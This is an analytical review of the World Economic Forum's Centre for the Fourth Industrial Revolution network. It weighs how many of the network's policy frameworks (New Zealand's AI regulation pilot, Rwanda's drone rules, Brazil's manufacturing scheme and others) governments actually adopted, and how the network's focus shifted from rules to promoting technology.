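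One of the three areas the June 2020 paper covers is a national conversation about AI, meant to win "social licence", or public approval, based on trust, for an organisation to do something risky. In the World Economic Forum's six steps, the organisers study the context, agree on principles, decide who will take part, design the events, analyse the responses and review the process. In New Zealand the conversation would have to include the Māori view of people as guardians of the land and everything on it, including intangible things such as data. The best advice is to tell participants beforehand how much influence they will have. The rest of the plan is general enough to suit a consultation on almost any subject.

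Another area is the government's capacity to regulate. At the San Francisco workshop, participants objected to a single AI regulator. They argued that AI has so many uses that the regulator's job would have no clear limits, and that treating all algorithms alike would ignore large differences in risk. Judging a medical device also takes different knowledge from judging a lending decision, and existing regulators already oversee some uses of AI. The paper therefore also considers a centre of excellence with a "friendly face", which would advise users of AI without monitoring them. The centre would be easier to set up than a regulator, but could do little if an agency ignored its advice.

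The remaining area is risk assessment. The project team wanted a method that governments and companies could adapt to weigh the benefits and harms of an AI system throughout its design and use. The team prioritized government systems because they affect important decisions about citizens.

In February 2022, replying to a freedom-of-information request about the project's results, New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (2022) said the pilot had ended in July 2021. Because of COVID-19, it had not reached the stage of developing a governance framework or consulting the public. The ministry added that New Zealand had not signed up to any AI commitments or standards through the Forum, and that the project's main purpose had been to learn from experts and share the country's experience.

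This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which the World Economic Forum wrote that the Centre had already "produced frameworks and guidelines" for all three areas. The most likely explanation is that the Forum was counting outlines such as the six-step plan, which the ministry did not consider a governance framework. The Forum's paper alone would give a count of three frameworks, while the ministry's letter supports a count of zero.

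The pandemic hurt the New Zealand pilot, since the organisers had to replace further workshops with webinars. But São Paulo ran both its pilots in 2021, so COVID-19 probably wasn't the only problem. The metro had a system to buy and a tender to write, which gave its staff a reason to finish. New Zealand's officials had no comparable deadline and could easily postpone a national conversation.

There is also no good reason to credit the project with New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments on government algorithms that public agencies began signing in July 2020. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment does not mention the charter in its account of the project. The officials involved may well have learned a lot, but the project produced nothing they could put into force.

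### Rwanda's drone rules

Rwanda's drone rules are performance-based, also called outcome-focused. They require the operator to show that the risk from its flights stays below an acceptable level. A prescriptive rule would typically require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which would rule out deliveries to a distant hospital, however safe the drone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone fails once in every 1,000 hours of flight and that a falling drone endangers anyone within 10 square metres. Over farmland with 100 people per square kilometre, about one crash in 1,000 would hit somebody, or one casualty per million flight hours. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, there would be one casualty per 20,000 hours. If the regulator allowed one per 100,000 hours, only the farmland route would pass. The operator could then make the drone five times as reliable,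 fit a parachute or fly around the town.

The answer depends heavily on the figures. The regulator needs engineers who can check the claimed failure rate, and a new company has few flight hours as evidence for it.

The World Economic Forum says the Centre's network helped design Rwanda's drone rules, but doesn't name the other drafters. It called the rules the world's first agile, performance-based approach to regulating drones. In January 2020 the Forum reported that Rwanda had applied them for one year. It described no smaller trial beforehand, so Rwanda seems to have tested the rules by putting them into force.

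In January 2020, the World Economic Forum reported that the national delivery programme had grown "200x", that Rwandan drone operators were expanding across Africa, and that the country would host the African Drone Forum that year. The Forum gave no starting date or unit for the growth figure, so it could refer to flights, parcels or hospitals served. The conference is weak evidence of success because the Forum was involved in organising it. The Forum also made these claims while welcoming Rwanda as the host of a new affiliate centre, when it had little reason to mention disappointments. The claims are too old to show whether the same rules apply in 2026.

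The timing also limits how much of the growth the Centre can claim. Zipline, an American company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, five months before the Centre opened and more than two years before the new policy took effect. The Rwandan government had found a way to permit long-distance deliveries without the Centre's framework. A service that starts small and works well will usually grow quickly even if the rules stay the same. The new policy may still have helped, perhaps by sparing operators a separate negotiation for each new kind of flight. A fair test would count the deliveries made since the policy took effect by companies that could not have flown under the earlier rules.

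It is even less certain whether other countries adopted the framework. In the same announcement, the World Economic Forum wrote that it was working with more than 15 of them to do so, but it did not name any that had. The Indian state of Telangana, which was preparing to deliver vaccines, blood and organs by drone in a project called Medicine from the Sky, was piloting a different document. This was the Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit, a collection of approaches to drone policy that governments can combine as they like. A task force of the UN's civil aviation agency also used the toolkit for its guidance on humanitarian drone flights.

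## How many frameworks became lasting policy

The World Economic Forum tried to count the whole portfolio in January 2020, when the Centre was almost three years old. Its press release gave the number of frameworks that the network had "created or piloted" as "more than 20" in the headline, "up to 20" in the summary and "almost 20" in the text.

### The tally of January 2020

The category is a bigger problem than the differences between the three wordings, because it mixes untried documents with trials and doesn't show how many became law. The unit is also unclear, so readers can't distinguish one framework in force in 15 countries from 15 frameworks in force in one country each, which would be a very different achievement.

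Calculating an adoption rate requires separate counts of frameworks at four stages: those the Centre has *published*, those a named government or company has *piloted*, those a government has *adopted* as law, regulation or standing guidance, and those *still in use* by officials. A framework can skip a stage, as Rwanda's drone rules apparently skipped the pilot.

The Forum listed 28 items in 2020. Five were groups of "new initiatives", and another five were unfinished, such as a plan for air-taxi policy in Los Angeles and a paper on driver-assistance systems in San Francisco. The remaining 18 best match the figure of "almost 20". By this reference's count, the Forum claimed no more than publication for eight of the 18, some kind of trial or early use for another eight, and government rules or guidance for two: Rwanda's drone rules and the model framework that Singapore's government created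 with the Forum for companies using AI.

The eight trials varied widely. The Forum wrote that it had piloted its guidance on blockchains for supply chains with, among others, Hitachi executives and 60 transport ministers. A group with that many ministers is unlikely to have tested the guidance in a working supply chain, so this was probably a demonstration or a workshop. Another pilot, on the security of connected industrial equipment, brought together more than 25 airports, airlines, insurers and other organisations to develop a way of measuring cyber risk, according to the World Economic Forum's *Technology Governance*, an undated list of projects. That is closer to designing a framework than to testing one. The Japanese centre's work was more concrete, since it had used an index of rural public transport to diagnose problems in nearly two dozen municipalities.

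### What became of the projects

Six projects on the list have a later history that is clear enough to compare with the Forum's claims in 2020.

| Project | Stage claimed in January 2020 | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for buying AI | Piloted in the UK, the UAE and Bahrain | Adopted as guidance in the UK and still in use in August 2026 |
| Rwanda's drone rules | In force for one year | Adopted; position in 2026 unclear |
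| Toolkit for drone operations | On trial in Telangana | Delivery service piloted; eight more Indian states copying it by January 2024 |
| Connected machinery for small Brazilian manufacturers | On trial at 130 companies | 80 companies reported in January 2024; expansion through a national programme planned |
| Limits on facial recognition | New initiative | Adopted by Interpol, according to the Forum |
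| AI regulation in New Zealand | New initiative | Ended in July 2021 without a framework |

Governments adopted at least three of the 18 frameworks, or 17%: the British purchasing guidelines, the Rwandan rules and the Singaporean framework. Official documents confirm that one of the 18, or 6%, became lasting policy: the British guidelines, which were still in use in 2026. Both shares are minimums, because governments may have adopted or kept using other frameworks without the Forum recording it. Three of the 18, including the AI toolkit for boards, were meant only for companies, so no government was likely to put them into law. Without those three, the adopted share is three of 15, or 20%.

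The facial-recognition project could change this assessment considerably. In 2022 the World Economic Forum reported that Interpol had adopted the framework and that it was "mandated in its 190 member countries". But Interpol coordinates national police forces and can't legislate for them. The mandate may cover only how those forces use Interpol's own systems, which would be a real achievement but much less than a law in 190 countries.

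The Indian drone project's delivery service spread to other states, possibly without the framework behind it. The Indian centre worked with the aviation ministry and two state governments to relax drone policy, then ran over 300 test flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. It later delivered medical supplies in remote parts of the Himalayas, and the Forum reported an 80% cut in delivery times. By January 2024, eight more states were copying the service, but the Forum did not mention the toolkit when it reported this. The states may have used the toolkit, or they may only have wanted faster deliveries.

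Brazil had the clearest dated target. In January 2020 the Forum wrote that by 2021 another 2,000 companies would join the 130 already in the pilot. The World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2022-2023* (2024) reported a test at 10 companies and a further check at 70, fewer in total than the original 130. The Forum did not explain the difference or mention the 2,000. Perhaps the 130 included companies that signed up and then dropped out, or the later figure covers only a revised version of the scheme.

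It did report a 200% return on investment within four and a half months among participating companies that implemented the scheme, a figure that excludes any company that gave up. The Forum also announced a much larger goal, for Brazil's industry ministry to use the framework in a national productivity programme and support 200,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2027. If the ministry does so, this will be one of the Centre's biggest successes. However, the Brazilian centre was supposed to help, and it ended in March 2024, two months after the announcement, according to the World Economic Forum's *C4IR Brazil*.

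### From testing rules to promoting technology

The network has published three impact reports, covering 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25. For the first, the World Economic Forum counted more than 100 initiatives, 40 technology pilots, 170 speaking engagements and 2,500 media mentions. The Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025) gave similar kinds of totals for the second, including more than 70 initiatives and over 14,000 participants at events. Both sets of figures measure activity, and neither includes the number of laws or frameworks that governments adopted.

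The case studies are more informative. The table sorts those in the first and third reports by their main result, using this reference's own classification.

| Main result | 2022–23 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or government policy | 2 | 2 |
| Forum or network framework piloted | 1 | 3 |
| Technology trial or tool | 4 | 2 |
| Training | 0 | 3 |
| Event or publication | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 |

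Some cases could go in more than one row, and the numbers are too small to show a trend in lawmaking. Still, the Forum traces none of the four policies to a particular framework of its own, and none of the four framework pilots had produced a law when the Forum reported on it. Malaysia came closest to producing one. Its prime minister made the Forum's scheme for cutting emissions in industrial areas part of the national agenda, and a group in the port of Bintulu agreed on targets for growth, jobs and emissions.

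Serbia's law on electronic sick leave is the best legislative result in the latest report. Employees used to carry paper forms between their doctor, their employer and the state health insurance fund, often while ill. The Serbian centre coordinated the reform from defining the problem to the working system, and developed the law, regulations and software together. More than 500 people took part in public discussions of the law. The World Economic Forum reported that the system handles more than 150,000 insured cases a year and estimated that it saves employers $7.5 million to $18 million annually.

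Saudi Arabia's quantum project looks much more like the Centre's original method than the work of the Serbian centre, which changed a law without a Forum framework. The Saudi centre ran the first national pilot of the Forum's Quantum Economy Blueprint, a guide to preparing a country for quantum technologies. It set up a steering committee and held workshops with officials, companies, academics and cybersecurity specialists, and a competition introduced foreign start-ups to Saudi organisations. The main result was a document of policy recommendations. The project may well have helped ministries avoid duplicating each other's work, but the Forum did not report that the government had accepted any of the recommendations.

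Telangana's life-sciences policy is the other government policy in the latest report. The World Economic Forum lists $25 billion of investment and 500,000 jobs under "Result", but these are targets for the end of the decade. The state's centre helped shape the part of the policy on the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes). It would be difficult to credit the centre with the investment even if all of it arrived.

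Follow-up is weak for technology trials too. In its first impact report, the Forum described a project with 7,000 chilli farmers in Telangana, who used digital tools to plan crops and analyse soil. Their yields rose by 21% and profits per acre by 18%, but the Forum described no comparison with farmers outside the project, and weather or chilli prices could explain part of the gains. The Indian centre planned to reach 500,000 farmers. The Forum's case study on the same initiative in its 2026 report covered two publications, a roundtable, a webinar and three task teams, and the next step was to turn research into "implementation pilots". It is unclear from the two reports whether the state expanded the original project by itself.

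The network's stated purpose has also changed. The World Economic Forum's *Our network is preparing humanity for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes a network founded to "co-design, test and disseminate" policy frameworks for governments and companies to adopt. By 2026 the Forum wrote of "driving the safe and equitable adoption of emerging technologies". It now uses "adoption" mostly for products, where it once used the word mainly for rules. All six stories in the Forum's *Our Impact* are about training or the use of technology, from AI tools for Rwandan health workers to online courses in Malaysia.

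The centres in Rwanda, Qatar and the UAE still describe designing and testing policy as part of their work, and Gulf Industry reported that the five centres announced at Davos in January 2026 would deliver "practical policy frameworks and pilots". The early Centre also had aims beyond rule-making, since the Brazilian scheme always aimed to get more machinery connected. However, the network now seems mainly to promote technology and sometimes work on policy.

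The hosts' interests probably explain much of the change. Rio de Janeiro agreed in June 2025 to pay $3 million over three years for a centre on AI and energy. Rio City Hall's *City Hall and World Economic Forum announce Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links the centre to a plan to build Latin America's largest data-centre hub. A mayor who wants data centres has much more use for the Forum's name and contacts than for a trial of stricter rules. The mayor expected the centre to be fully operational in the second half of 2025, but it was not on the network's list in June 2026.

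### Centres that left the list

The network grew from 15 centres in 2022 to 24 in 2026, but turnover was high. Of the 15 centres, nine were in countries that still had a centre on the 2026 list. The other six were in San Francisco, Japan, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Norway and Turkey. Two newer American centres, in Texas and Michigan, were on the list in January 2025 but not in June 2026. The network began in California, but by then it listed no centre in the United States.

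A centre's absence from the list doesn't prove that it closed. The Forum describes Turkey's centre as active from 2020 to 2023 and also gives an end date for Brazil's, but it gives no reasons. Norway's centre, HUB Ocean, was founded by the industrial investment company Aker and could carry on outside the network. Kazakhstan's was still listed in January 2025. Japan's was listed a year earlier, and the only event on the Forum's *C4IR Japan* page is a review of the centre's first five years, 2018 to 2023. San Francisco's absence may reflect a reorganisation, because the Forum staff who compiled the latest report work for a differently named unit, the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation.

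Expired agreements may explain some of the others. The Forum announced a renewal of the UAE centre in 2025, which suggests that membership runs for a fixed term. Rio's budget covered three years. A new government or a tight budget could easily end such an arrangement without any dispute over the work.

Some centres stayed on the list but changed form. South Africa's first centre, at a national research council, was active from 2019 to 2023, and the University of Pretoria now hosts a new one for industry and technology. In Colombia, the Forum and the city of Medellín agreed in 2024 to re-establish a centre, according to domain-b's *WEF to relaunch Medellin Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution in Colombia* (2024). The earlier centre had tested digital farming with 700 farmers and aimed to reach 4,000. The new one works on government technology, cities and AI.

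Turnover among local offices matters because the Centre relies on them to spread its frameworks. Of Brazil and the four countries that took up its manufacturing scheme, only Saudi Arabia appears to have kept the same centre throughout. Britain had no centre in the network until January 2026, yet it kept the AI purchasing guidelines in use for six years. Writing a framework into a government's own guidance seems to protect it better than having a local office does.

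### Credit for a policy

When a government passes a law after working with a centre, it may have intended to pass much the same law anyway. The centre's influence is hardest to judge where the government also hosts it. Serbia's Office for IT and eGovernment hosts the Serbian centre, and its director praised the sick-leave law in the Forum's report. Rwanda's technology ministry hosts the Rwandan centre, which helped the ministry and the German development agency GIZ write a national AI policy. In such cases, a reform credited to the centre may be officials' usual work under another name. The network may have helped them do that work better, but the Forum would need to show what the network added.

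An evaluator could compare the government's plans before the project with the final text, look for provisions that came from the Centre's draft, and ask officials which documents they used. There is good evidence of the Forum's influence on the British guidelines, because the government describes them as joint work with the Forum. The Forum's claim that its Japanese centre persuaded the government to make agile governance a principle of digital reform is harder to assess. Japan's economy ministry helped to set up that centre, so the government may also have influenced the centre's advice.

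A strict test can also understate the Centre's influence. A fellow who returns to a ministry after a year may use what they learned for a decade without citing a toolkit. A count of national laws would miss the UN task force's use of the drone toolkit for its own guidance.

Selective reporting has the opposite effect. The Forum compiles its impact reports from submissions by the centres, which have an incentive to report their successes. The 13 case studies in the latest report come from ten centres, and none describes a failed trial. One, on space debris, cites a "100% endorsement rate" for a framework that the Forum calls proof that "global consensus is possible". The consultation had 52 participants from 11 countries. Their agreement is encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to draft a framework are much more likely to endorse it than governments that stayed away.

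A pilot can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to adoption. If every pilot led to adoption, the trials would probably not be testing anything. A city that tries a rule in one district and drops it has spared the other districts a bad rule. New Zealand's ministry valued its project for what officials learned, even though it produced no framework. India's test flights would have been useful even if they had failed, because the government would have learned of the problems before hospitals relied on the service.

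But other governments can benefit from a failed pilot only if somebody publishes what went wrong. For each trial, the Forum could record the question, the result and the host's decision, including a decision to stop. A framework that officials rejected for good reasons now looks the same in the network's reports as one they forgot about.
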